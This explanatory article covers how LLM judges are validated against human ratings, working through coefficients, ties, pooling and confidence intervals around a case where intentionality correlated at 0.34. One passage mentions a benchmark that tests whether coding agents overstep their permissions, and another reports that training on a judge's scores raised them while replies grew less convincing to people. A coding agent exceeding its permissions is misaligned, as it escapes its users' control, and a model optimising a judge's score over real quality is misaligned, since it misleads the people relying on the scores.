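# Validating LLM judges against human ratings, and why dimensions such as intentionality agree weakly

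## LLM judges, rated dimensions and a case where intentionality scored 0.34

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or labels a text against criteria written in its prompt. Researchers use judges to grade summaries, chatbot replies and much else that people used to grade, and they sometimes use the scores as rewards when training another model. A judge costs far less than a group of paid raters. Researchers usually validate a judge by having people rate a small sample of the same texts and checking how closely the judge's scores follow theirs. How strongly this supports trusting the judge depends on details that many papers leave out.

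For years, the automatic alternatives to human raters were standard formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a generated text shares with a reference text. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) pointed out that such formulas correlate rather poorly with human ratings, especially on tasks that call for creativity, and they prompted the language model GPT-4 for scores instead.

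Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation, using language models for most of the reading. They found LLM judges in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% by 2025, when 43% had human evaluation. In 2025, 16% of papers checked their judge against human evaluation, roughly one in three of those that used a judge. Over the whole period, 179 papers used both a judge and human evaluation without comparing the two. About three quarters of these had measured at least one quality both ways, so they had the data for a comparison.

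### What goes in and what comes out

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole operation in one line:

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the thing under evaluation and C is its context, meaning the instructions and, for a chatbot reply, the conversation so far. The sign ⊕ joins the two into one input. P_LLM is the language model, which continues that input piece by piece, and E is the evaluation read from the continuation, which can be a score, a label, a choice or a sentence. The model has no separate scoring part, so it produces a "4" the way it produces any other text. Gu and colleagues warn that even minor changes to the prompt can make the results unstable.

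The rubric is the part of the prompt that explains what the scores mean. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) uses a typical one, adapted from G-Eval with small changes, to rate the coherence of a news summary. It defines coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences" and adds that a summary should build into an organised body of information about its topic. The instructions are to read the article and find its main points, compare the summary with the article, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The prompt ends with a form that has space for one digit.

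Judges of dialogue receive much the same input, plus the conversation. In *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026), the judge scores each reply for informativeness, coherence and "humanness", again from 1 to 5. The humanness rubric describes a 1 (unnatural, the speaker does not seem human) and a 5 (natural, the speaker seems human), but gives no criteria for telling a 2 from a 3.

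*From Generation to Judgment* (2024) sorts LLM judges by input (one text, a pair or a longer list) and by output (a score, a ranking or a selection of the best). A judge that picks the better of two summaries doesn't need a scale, and Gu and colleagues cite evidence that models and people agree more in such pairwise choices than in scores. But a researcher who wants to know how good a single reply is, or who needs a reward for it, generally asks for a number.

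Even a long rubric leaves much open to interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, which relies on phrases like "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification". Political traditions differ over what those phrases cover, and an LLM judge has to settle on one interpretation to give a score. A group of people would probably settle on several, and the spread of their scores would reveal the ambiguity, which a single score from the judge hides.

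### Why one text gets several scores

Suppose someone asks a friend, "Are you coming on Saturday?" and the friend answers, "Saturday comes after Friday." The reply is fluent, grammatical and true, but it doesn't answer the question. If a chatbot replied this way, it might get a middling overall score, and its developer couldn't tell from that score what to fix. So researchers score dimensions of quality, such as fluency, relevance or style, separately.

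Splitting a rating into dimensions also matters for the judge, because a judge can be good at one dimension and bad at another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human ratings and found that none was best across all the properties. They advise validating a judge separately for each task.

Each dimension has a construct, the quality that its ratings should measure. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scheme from political science that traces the steps from construct to score. It starts with a background concept, meaning everything people might understand by, say, coherence. The researcher narrows this to one explicit definition, then chooses an indicator (here the judge with its prompt) to produce scores from that definition. Errors can enter at every stage, but a correlation with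 human ratings compares only the final scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) similarly criticizes the field for adopting correlation with people as its main test of judges without asking which aspects of human judgment the judges were correlating with.

### How a validation runs

The researcher first draws a sample of items for both the judge and people to rate. Each item is one text, or one reply together with its conversation. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend a random sample with some deliberately hard cases added, since these are more likely to reveal the judge's weaknesses.

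A panel of human annotators then rates every item on every dimension. Their ratings are combined into one number per item, usually the mean or the majority vote, which serves as the human reference. The judge scores the same items, ideally from the same instructions. Bavaresco and colleagues gave their models the human raters' original guidelines wherever these were available, adding only an instruction to pick one of the permitted answers and not explain it. When a model still refused or rambled, the researchers substituted a random permitted answer so that every model had the same number of judgments.

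The last step is to compare the judge's scores with the human ratings, one dimension at a time. For scores on a scale, the usual measure is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is near 1 if the judge gives high scores to the items that people rated highly, and near 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated.

*SocialPersona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised chatbot replies, gives a small example of the whole procedure. Three annotators rated 30 replies, and the mean of their scores served as the human reference. For each dimension, the paper reports how well the annotators agreed with each other and how well the scores of two judges, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max, correlated with the reference. Both figures were lowest for coverage, which suggests that this dimension is hard for anyone to rate. A reader who saw only the judges' correlations would have attributed the weakness to the judges.

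Researchers usually try several prompts and models for an LLM judge and keep the combination that correlates best with the human ratings. If they then report the correlation on the same items they used to choose, part of the figure is luck, because one of twenty prompts will happen to suit those particular items. Using a fresh set of rated items avoids this problem but requires more annotation.

### Fifty dialogues and four correlations

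In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) wanted to train a language model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. For one of their methods, they planned to get the reward from a judge that compares the model's reply with the person's actual reply. Appendix D describes how they determined, before training, which judge to use and which dimensions it could score.

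Their items were 50 samples from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Li, Su and colleagues (2017), in *DailyDialog*, built it from human-written language and labelled it by hand with emotions and with what they call communication intention. (Such labels classify the conversation as it stands. They are no substitute for ratings of how well some new reply would do in it.)

Gandhi and colleagues chose four dimensions: intentionality, style, semantic similarity and information completeness. They trace these to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how people convey meaning in conversation. Semantic similarity is how close a new reply is in meaning to the person's real reply, and information completeness is how much of the real reply's content the new one contains. Intentionality, if read in Grice's spirit, is how well a reply conveys the communicative purpose a speaker would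 have at that point in the conversation.

They tried three judges. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are small open models with about three billion parameters each, and Claude Opus 4.5 is a much larger commercial model from Anthropic. Each dimension got its own call to the model. The researchers had also tried asking for all four scores at once, but separate calls produced reasoning that was easier to interpret and to debug. Claude was the strongest of the three, and its correlations with the human ratings, after what the paper calls "extensive prompt engineering", were these:

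| Dimension | Correlation with human ratings | Used as a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | 0.34 | no |
| Style | 0.35 | no |
| Semantic similarity | above 0.5 | yes |
| Information completeness | above 0.5 | yes |

Claude did not become the judge in training, because calling it so many times would have cost too much. Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen's scores with Claude's on 100 samples, found correlations above 0.5 on the two dimensions they had kept, and used Qwen. This is a weaker guarantee than it looks. If Claude correlates at 0.5 with people and Qwen at 0.5 with Claude, then Qwen's own correlation with people could in principle lie anywhere between −0.5 and 1. Qwen did score the 50 human-rated samples as well, but the human correlations in the appendix are Claude's alone. (Training on Qwen's scores duly raised those scores, while the model's replies became less convincing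 to people.)

### What Appendix D leaves out

The appendix is short, but Gandhi and colleagues were choosing a reward, and dropping two doubtful dimensions was careful for that purpose. Their sample of 50 is not unusually small; *SocialPersona* has 30. But the gaps in the appendix matter if 0.34 is used as evidence about language models and human intentions, as readers may be tempted to use it.

The most serious one is that the appendix gives neither the definition of intentionality the raters worked from nor the one in Claude's prompt. The definition above is a reasonable guess, but a rater could just as well have asked whether the new reply has the same purpose as the real one, or whether it seems to have any purpose at all. If the people answered one of these questions and Claude another, the correlation would be low even if both answered well. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*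 (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users contradict them, avoids this problem by giving the expert annotator and the judge the same codebook. Gandhi and colleagues also do not state whose replies the raters saw, and rating replies from a weak model, a strong model or a real person would be quite different tests.

The paper doesn't report how many people rated the 50 samples used to validate the judge, or how far they agreed with each other. It does report that two annotators worked independently in a separate experiment, where people chose between real and generated replies. If only one person rated the validation samples, the human reference reflects that person's opinions and quirks.

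Gandhi and colleagues also report a "correlation" without naming the coefficient, although the common ones can give different values for the same scores, and they give no uncertainty interval for any of the four figures. It is also unclear which samples they used for prompt engineering. If they used these 50, then 0.34 is the best result of many attempts, and new samples would probably give a lower one. Chehbouni and colleagues address this situation in their checklist, where they ask which prompts and models the researchers tested, how each performed, and why they stopped testing.

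### Three readings of 0.34

Chance may have strongly affected the 0.34 score. With only fifty items, the interval around it is wide, and another fifty conversations from DailyDialog could have produced a noticeably higher or lower number. Chance may also have affected the gap between intentionality and the two dimensions above 0.5. If so, the remedy is to rate more items, which is fairly inexpensive.

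Noisy human ratings would also weaken the correlation. If people disagree about how well a reply carries a speaker's purpose, their average rating is unreliable, and even an excellent judge will correlate with it only modestly. Agreement between human raters varies enormously from task to task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so noise in their ratings can explain little of a judge's disagreement with them. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge and the expert reached only 0.52 on Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, when coding what became of the disputed claim. But two human experts coding 100 of the same 320 responses reached only 0.54, so the judge's agreement with the expert was close to the agreement between humans. We can't tell where the 0.34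 for intentionality falls between these two cases without knowing how well its raters agreed.

Claude may also have scored the wrong construct, such as politeness or relevance to the last remark. These overlap with a speaker's purpose but differ from it when the speaker refuses indirectly or teases. This could be true even if the sample was also small and the raters were noisy. If Claude did score the wrong construct, more items would only give a more precise estimate of the low correlation, and more raters would not bring Claude's scores closer to what the speaker meant.

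## What correlation and agreement coefficients measure

Researchers can compare a judge with people using at least half a dozen coefficients, most of which measure either correlation or agreement. Correlation coefficients measure whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones, while agreement coefficients measure whether the judge gives the same scores as people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found correlations of 0.40 to 0.94 between judges and experts in 13 studies, and recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately.

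Correlation and agreement coefficients can differ widely, for example when people score eight items 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and the judge scores each item one point lower.

### Three correlations

Pearson's r measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight-line relationship:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the human and judge scores for item i, and x̄ and ȳ are their means, which are 3.5 and 2.5 in the example. Each item's two scores differ from their respective means by the same amount, so the numerator and denominator both equal 10 and r is 1. It would still be 1 if the judge halved every score. Pearson's r suits scales with roughly equal steps, where going from 1 to 2 means about as much as going from 4 to 5. It is also sensitive to outliers. When Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one very distant point to a noisy set of scores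 in *Ties Matter*, r was 0.99 and Kendall's τ was 0.82.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores, with tied items sharing their average rank. It needs only a meaningful order, so it suits ratings whose steps may be unequal. If there are no ties, it simplifies to:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Ratings from 1 to 5 nearly always contain ties, so the longer calculation is safer. The shifted judge ranks the items exactly as people do, and ρ is 1.

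Kendall's τ-b also needs only an order, but compares items two at a time:

τ-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)]

C is the number of pairs that the judge and people put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and T_m is the number tied only in the judge's. The eight items in the example make 28 pairs. Four are tied in both sets of scores and drop out, and the other 24 are in the same order, so τ-b is 24/24, or 1.

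### Agreement coefficients

The judge in the example never gives the same score as people, so exact agreement is 0. Cohen's κ corrects exact agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is the share of items to which both raters give the same label. The chance agreement p_e is the share that would match if each rater kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels at random. In the example, the scores 2, 3 and 4 each make up a quarter of both sets, so p_e is 3 × 1/16, or 0.1875. That makes κ about −0.23, which is worse than chance.

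Plain κ suits two raters and labels without an order, such as "refuses" and "complies". On a 1-to-5 scale it counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted κ instead weights each disagreement by its square:

κ_w = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

In the example, the observed mean squared difference is 1, because every score is off by one. Pairing every human score with every judge score gives an expected value of 3.5, so κ_w is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71. For human scores x and judge scores y, κ_w can also be written as 2·cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]. It equals Pearson's r if the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, and otherwise it is closer to zero.

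Krippendorff's α has a similar form:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement within items, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores, whichever item or rater they come from. The researcher chooses a measure of disagreement that suits the data, such as "same or different" for labels or squared differences for numerical scores. In the example, α is 1 − 1/3.2, or about 0.69, with squared differences and −0.20 with "same or different".

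Krippendorff's α can handle more than two raters, and the number of raters can vary between items. But *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that α assumes raters are interchangeable, and an LLM judge and a human rater are not. The paper adds that chance correction is designed for random errors, while machines tend to make systematic ones.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. One common version is:

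ICC(2,1) = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_raters + σ²_error)

The three terms are the variance between items, the variance between raters' average scores, and the remaining variance. In the example, they are 1.43, 0.5 and 0, which gives an ICC of 0.74. The ICC suits numerical scores from raters who all rated the same items. *FindLink* (2026), which tests how well models assess connections between scientific findings, gives the full label as "two-way random effects, absolute agreement, single measurement". "Single measurement" means that the figure describes one rater's scores.

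ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average of k raters' scores. It is normally higher than the single-rater version, and is 0.85 in the example. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports an ICC of this kind, 0.996 for the mean of nine annotators. A third version measures only consistency and drops the rater term, so the coefficient for the shifted judge returns to 1. If a paper reports "an ICC" without naming the version, the value for these same scores could be 0.74, 0.85 or 1.

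| Coefficient | What it measures | Data it suits | Shifted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | Fit to a straight line | Scores with roughly equal steps | 1 |
| Spearman's ρ | Similarity of rank order | Ordered scores | 1 |
| Kendall's τ-b | Pairs in the same order against pairs in opposite orders | Ordered scores | 1 |
| Cohen's κ | Identical labels, beyond chance | Unordered labels, two raters | −0.23 |
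| Quadratic-weighted κ | Closeness of scores, beyond chance | Ordered scores, two raters | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's α (squared differences) | Closeness of scores, beyond chance | Numerical scores, any number of raters | 0.69 |
| ICC(2,1) | Share of variance due to items | Numerical scores, same raters throughout | 0.74 |

An LLM judge can rank items much as humans do but score them lower. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated ten AI-written business decisions on four dimensions. The rank correlation (ρ) over all 40 pairs of scores was 0.715, but Claude's average was 3.53 and the managers' was 4.58, and only 57.5% of Claude's scores fell within a point of the managers' mean. The researchers chose rank correlations because agreement coefficients assume interchangeable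 raters. That is reasonable for comparing decisions with each other, since a uniformly strict judge still ranks them correctly, but it doesn't show whether a 3.5 from Claude means the same as a 3.5 from a manager.

Comparing raw agreement with κ can mislead when the two are calculated on different sets of comparisons. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. Exact agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than κ for every judge. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, because the exact-agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. Norman et al. attribute the gap to chance, but they describe the three labels (A, B and tie) as balanced, so chance agreement should be about a third. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact agreement of 0.849 would then give a κ of about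 0.77, well above the reported 0.511.

### Scores bunched at one end

A correlation is informative only if the ratings vary enough. Suppose people give seven items a 5 and one item a 4, and the judge also gives seven 5s and one 4 but gives the 4 to a different item. They agree exactly on six of the eight items and differ by one point on the other two, yet r and κ are both −0.14.

In *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and human volunteers rated machine-written conversations in five languages. On toxicity, where 5 means harmless, GPT-4o gave every conversation a 5. Because its scores had no variance, r was undefined (zero divided by zero). The human mean was 4.70, and the researchers concluded that people and the judge both considered the conversations mostly harmless.

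The high average is very weak evidence that GPT-4o can detect toxicity, because a judge that always answers 5 would get the same result on any set of mostly harmless conversations. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 0.74, which is too large for a mixture of 4s and 5s, so some must have been below 4. GPT-4o evidently missed whatever those raters objected to.

A judge can also give similar scores to items that vary. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges scored candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Judges built on GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while those built on Qwen3 models gave mostly scores near 10, which barely separated good solutions from bad ones.

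Bunching may not explain every low correlation, however. Ozturk Birim and colleagues use it to explain why ρ was only 0.53 for actionability, where the managers' mean was 4.61. But the managers' mean for constraint adherence was even higher, at 4.66, and ρ there was 0.90. Claude's scores were much higher for actionability than for constraint adherence, so its scores may have been the bunched ones. With ten items per dimension, the low ρ may also have been due to chance. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports a correlation near zero between human and GPT-4o grading of Japanese answers, and attributes it both to bunching, since the human scores were all close to 25%, and to having only four questions.

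With labels, the equivalent problem arises when one label dominates. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their permissions, found κ near zero or below for several judges on some types of violation. Violations were rare, so two raters who nearly always answer "no violation" would agree most of the time by chance, and a few disagreements were enough to push κ that low. The judges also made real mistakes, mostly on very long logs.

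*ContextAdapt* (2026) shows how much κ depends on the mix of labels. Two of its LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agreed with each other on 90.8% of outcomes in the main dataset and 83.7% in a second one, yet κ was lower in the main dataset (0.453 against 0.491). These figures imply chance agreement of about 83% in the main dataset and 68% in the second. It is therefore risky to compare κ between datasets or to describe it with a phrase such as "substantial agreement".

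Almost any judge will correlate highly with human ratings on a sample that runs from gibberish to excellent replies, because the extremes are easy to score. Gandhi and colleagues don't describe the spread of human scores for intentionality. If the 50 replies were all about equally purposeful, the judge that scored 0.34 could do much better on a more varied set.

### Ties from coarse scales

LLM judges usually give whole-number scores and use only a few of them, so many items get the same score. Deutsch and colleagues found that a GPT-4 judge of machine translation gave both translations the same score in 47% to 70% of pairs, depending on the languages. Older trained metrics that produce decimal scores did so in about 1% of pairs.

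Some of a metric's ties are correct, because people also rate many translations as equally good, but τ-b gives no credit for them. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, which misorders one of the 15 pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which separates six pairs that people tied. The two metrics' τ-b values are nearly identical, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose counting the share of pairs that a metric orders or ties correctly, which gives 0.93 and 0.60.

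Ties can also inflate an average correlation. Researchers often calculate a correlation separately for each source text and average the results. If a metric gives all translations of one text the same score, the correlation for that text is undefined and usually left out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse groups, and its average correlation rose sharply because the difficult texts had dropped out.

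Averaging several runs of a judge puts its scores on a finer scale. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) note that the mean of three annotators' ratings on a 1-to-5 scale can take 13 values, while a single run of a judge can take only five. They found that Pearson and Spearman correlations generally rose as they averaged more runs, while Kendall's τ barely changed. So if one study runs its judge once and another averages ten runs, part of the difference in r may come from the finer scale.

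### Pooling scores with different averages

Suppose a judge and a panel each rate four replies for fluency and for intentionality:

| | Human scores | Judge's scores | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0 |
| Intentionality | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0 |
| All eight together | | | 0.90 |

Within each dimension, the judge's scores are unrelated to the human ones. The pooled correlation is 0.90 only because the judge and the humans both rate the replies as more fluent than purposeful. Pooling has the same effect if the two rows are a strong and a weak chatbot, or an easy and a hard question.

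Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts with four replies each. GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100, and its correlation with the dataset's reference scores was 0.47. Within prompts (that is, after subtracting each prompt's average) it was 0.27. Most of the variance was between prompts: 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference scores. A pooled correlation is the sum of a between-prompt part and a within-prompt part:

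r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within

The second part comes to only about 0.06, so roughly 0.41 of the 0.47 reflects agreement on which prompts get good replies overall.

That does not help in choosing the best of several replies to one prompt. When Landesberg used the judge to choose, it achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice. Part of the reason was that the judge used only about 20 different scores and tied two thirds of the pairs. In a separate test with two replies per prompt, asking GPT-5 directly which was better raised the figure from 21% to 61%.

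When a judge's scores are used as rewards, training depends largely on which of several replies to the same prompt scores higher. If the 50 samples of Gandhi and colleagues came from 50 different conversations, their correlations, including the two above 0.5, would not directly measure how well the judge ranks replies to the same prompt.

Pooling can also lower a correlation. In the study by Ozturk Birim and colleagues, the pooled ρ was 0.715, well below the ρ for justification quality (0.92) and constraint adherence (0.90). The managers gave constraint adherence the highest average of the four dimensions and Claude gave it the lowest, which probably lowered the pooled ρ.

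Gao and colleagues compared the main ways of grouping scores, using 32 automatic metrics, 18 of them LLM judges. The choice of grouping affected the ranking of the metrics more than the choice of coefficient did. Pearson's r, calculated on all the scores pooled together, was best at telling metrics apart and gave the most stable rankings. These advantages matter when data is limited, but Landesberg's result shows that a stable ranking may reflect something other than what the user needs.

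### Averages of systems and scores of single items

Many validations average the scores for each chatbot or other system, then correlate the judge's averages with the human averages. Averaging cancels much of the random error in single scores, and a judge that is equally strict with every system still ranks them correctly, so the correlation is often very high.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges mark trivia answers from nine models as correct or incorrect. They used Scott's π to measure agreement with human labels. It resembles κ but uses one shared set of label frequencies to calculate chance agreement. The small model Mistral 7B reached only 0.66, compared with 0.96 between people, and a plain text search for the reference answer reached 0.64. Yet the rankings these two judges produced correlated with the human ranking at 0.98 and 0.99, about as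 well as GPT-4 Turbo's. The text search would therefore be enough for someone who only wants to know which model is best at trivia.

A high correlation between average human and judge scores can hide large errors for individual systems. *FindLink* reports an r of 0.958 across 12 systems, but one of them, Hunyuan-7B, averaged 3.48 from human reviewers and 2.25 from the judge on a scale from 0 to 5. These correlations have only one data point per system, however many texts people rated. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compares its judge with people at the level of models, using five models.

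A reward or a filter works on single replies, so a judge used for either needs to be validated by correlating its scores with human ratings of individual replies. For intentionality, a judge might correctly find that one chatbot is more purposeful than another on average but be unable to tell which individual replies missed the speaker's point.

### What to report for each dimension

For each dimension, a useful report gives both a correlation and an agreement coefficient that falls if the judge is too strict or too lenient. For 1-to-5 ratings, Spearman's ρ and quadratic-weighted κ are a reasonable pair. For unordered labels, the report should give κ with the raw agreement and the frequency of each label. It should also state the exact version of each coefficient, especially for the ICC, how ties are treated, and whether scores are grouped by prompt or system.

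The coefficients are much easier to interpret next to the scores themselves. On a five-point scale, a table of human scores against judge scores has only 25 cells, and readers can quickly see bunching, ties and a shifted average. If there is no room for the table, the mean and standard deviation of both sets and the share of judge scores within one point of the human score give most of the same information. For a judge that will choose between replies, Landesberg recommends adding the within-prompt correlation, the share of ties, and how often the judge picks the best reply.

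A single figure for all dimensions hides most of the differences between them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges reached a κ of 0.74 with the human consensus. For individual criteria, κ ranged from 0.34 for embellishing what the user said to 0.97 for failing to refer the user to help. A developer who saw only the 0.74 might rely on the judges to catch embellishment. Gandhi and colleagues reported their four dimensions separately. The average of the four correlations would have been above 0.42 and would have given no reason to drop intentionality and style.

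## What a small annotated sample can show

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports that Claude's ratings correlate with human ratings at 0.34 for intentionality and above 0.5 for the two dimensions kept as rewards, all measured on the same 50 samples. To see roughly how far off these figures might be, a reader can calculate an approximate confidence interval from each correlation and the number of samples.

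### An interval for a correlation

Let R be the correlation that researchers would find if they could rate an unlimited supply of similar items, and r the correlation in a sample of n items. If the scores follow a normal distribution, r varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about

(1 − R²) / √n

This is awkward to use, because the spread depends on R, which nobody knows. The statistician Ronald Fisher solved the problem by converting r to a scale on which the spread is the same whatever R is. If f is the conversion, the spread of f(r) is about f′(R) times the spread of r. For the two to multiply to a constant, f′(R) has to be 1/(1 − R²), and the function with that slope is

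z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

On the new scale, the standard error is close to 1/√(n − 3), where the 3 corrects for small samples. A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below z to 1.96 above it. The last step is to convert both ends back into correlations.

For intentionality, r = 0.34 gives z = 0.354. With 50 items the standard error is 1/√47, or 0.146, so the interval on the z scale runs from 0.068 to 0.640. Converted back, that is 0.07 to 0.56. The same steps for a correlation of 0.50 give 0.26 to 0.68. (Converting also keeps the interval within bounds. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) reports an interval calculated without it that extended beyond the values a correlation can take.)

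| Items | Interval around 0.34 | Interval around 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.06 to 0.65 | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.07 to 0.56 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.15 to 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.21 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

Claude's scores for intentionality would be close to useless if their true agreement with the human ratings were 0.07, but at 0.56 they would have met the same standard as the two accepted dimensions. Fifty items are too few to tell which is closer to the truth. The interval just excludes zero, so it is unlikely that the scores are entirely unrelated to the human ones.

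Many papers report a p-value instead of an interval, and it usually tests only whether the correlation is zero. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal court judgments, also validated its judge on 50 cases, with four legal experts. Spearman's ρ ranged from 0.453 for consistency with the facts to 0.770 for consistency of the verdict, each with p < 0.001, and the paper calls the alignment robust. But the 95% confidence interval around 0.453 runs from about 0.2 to 0.65. The small p-value shows only that the judge scores factual consistency better than chance, which is a weak standard for judging legal writing.

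### Is intentionality really the weaker dimension?

The intervals around 0.34 and 0.50 overlap heavily. A better test of whether the two correlations differ than checking for overlap is to divide the gap between their z values by its standard error. The gap is 0.549 − 0.354 = 0.195. If the correlations came from separate samples of 50, the standard error would be √(2/47), or 0.206, so the z values would differ by about 0.95 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

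The two correlations actually come from the same 50 samples, and an unusually easy or confusing set of conversations could push both of them up or down together. They share no set of scores, though: one compares human and judge ratings of intentionality, the other human and judge ratings of, say, semantic similarity. Statisticians call such correlations dependent and non-overlapping. The test for them is

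(z₁ − z₂) × √(n − 3) / √(2 − 2c)

where c is the correlation between the sampling errors of the two estimates. Researchers can calculate c from the six correlations among the four sets of scores. Suppose that people's ratings of intentionality and similarity correlate at 0.5, that the judge's two sets of scores correlate at 0.6, and that each side's scores on one dimension correlate at 0.3 with the other side's scores on the other. Then c is about 0.27 and the difference rises from 0.95 to 1.11 standard errors. To reach 1.96, c would have to be about 0.77, which would take correlations of around 0.9 between the two dimensions for both the people and the judge. At that point it would be doubtful whether they were two dimensions at all.

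A bootstrap can replace the formula. The researcher draws 50 items at random from the 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each item keeps all four of its scores. The researcher recalculates both correlations, records the difference between them, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form an interval. If it includes zero, the data do not show which dimension has weaker agreement.

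Gandhi and colleagues report the accepted dimensions only as above 0.5, so the real gap may be wider than 0.16. Assuming the correlations are independent, one would need to be about 0.64 to differ significantly from 0.34 on 50 items. If both accepted dimensions were only slightly above 0.5, the four results would be compatible with no difference between dimensions, because a true correlation of about 0.43 on all four would produce a spread at least this wide more than half the time in samples of 50.

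Dropping intentionality as a reward was still probably the better choice, but the 50 samples are weak evidence that language models are generally worse at judging intentions than similarity of meaning.

When researchers compare two judges on one dimension, both correlations use the same human ratings, and the Williams test accounts for this overlap. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) applied the test to correlations between people and language models, found no significant differences (p > 0.05), and concluded that their evaluations were "statistically indistinguishable". That conclusion is too strong, because a test with little data will miss most differences, even large ones. To show that the difference was small, the paper would have needed to report an interval for it.

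### How many items a validation needs

The number of items needed depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.1 in either direction takes about 220 items. Estimating a correlation of around 0.34 with the same precision takes about 300, because estimates of weaker correlations vary more from sample to sample. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many items.

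Comparisons are more expensive. Power is the chance that a test finds a difference of a given size if it exists. With 50 items per correlation, the power to separate 0.34 from 0.50 is only about 16%. For 80% power, the calculation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.195)² + 3

or about 415 items per correlation, if each comes from its own sample. Rating the same items on both dimensions reduces this somewhat. With c at 0.27, as in the example above, about 300 would do.

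These numbers are discouraging for anyone who has to pay experts. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) describe the problem for old programming languages such as COBOL, where both experts and their evaluations are scarce. But a small sample can be enough if the differences are large. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a study of judges used to evaluate measures of model uncertainty, found that relatively few annotations were enough to distinguish its judges reliably. It cautions that this may depend on the task and recommends Bayesian intervals to check whether a sample was large enough. It also warns against choosing a judge based on published work in a different setting. A researcher with 50 items can therefore reasonably look for a plainly bad judge, but 50 items are probably too few to rank two dimensions that differ by 0.16.

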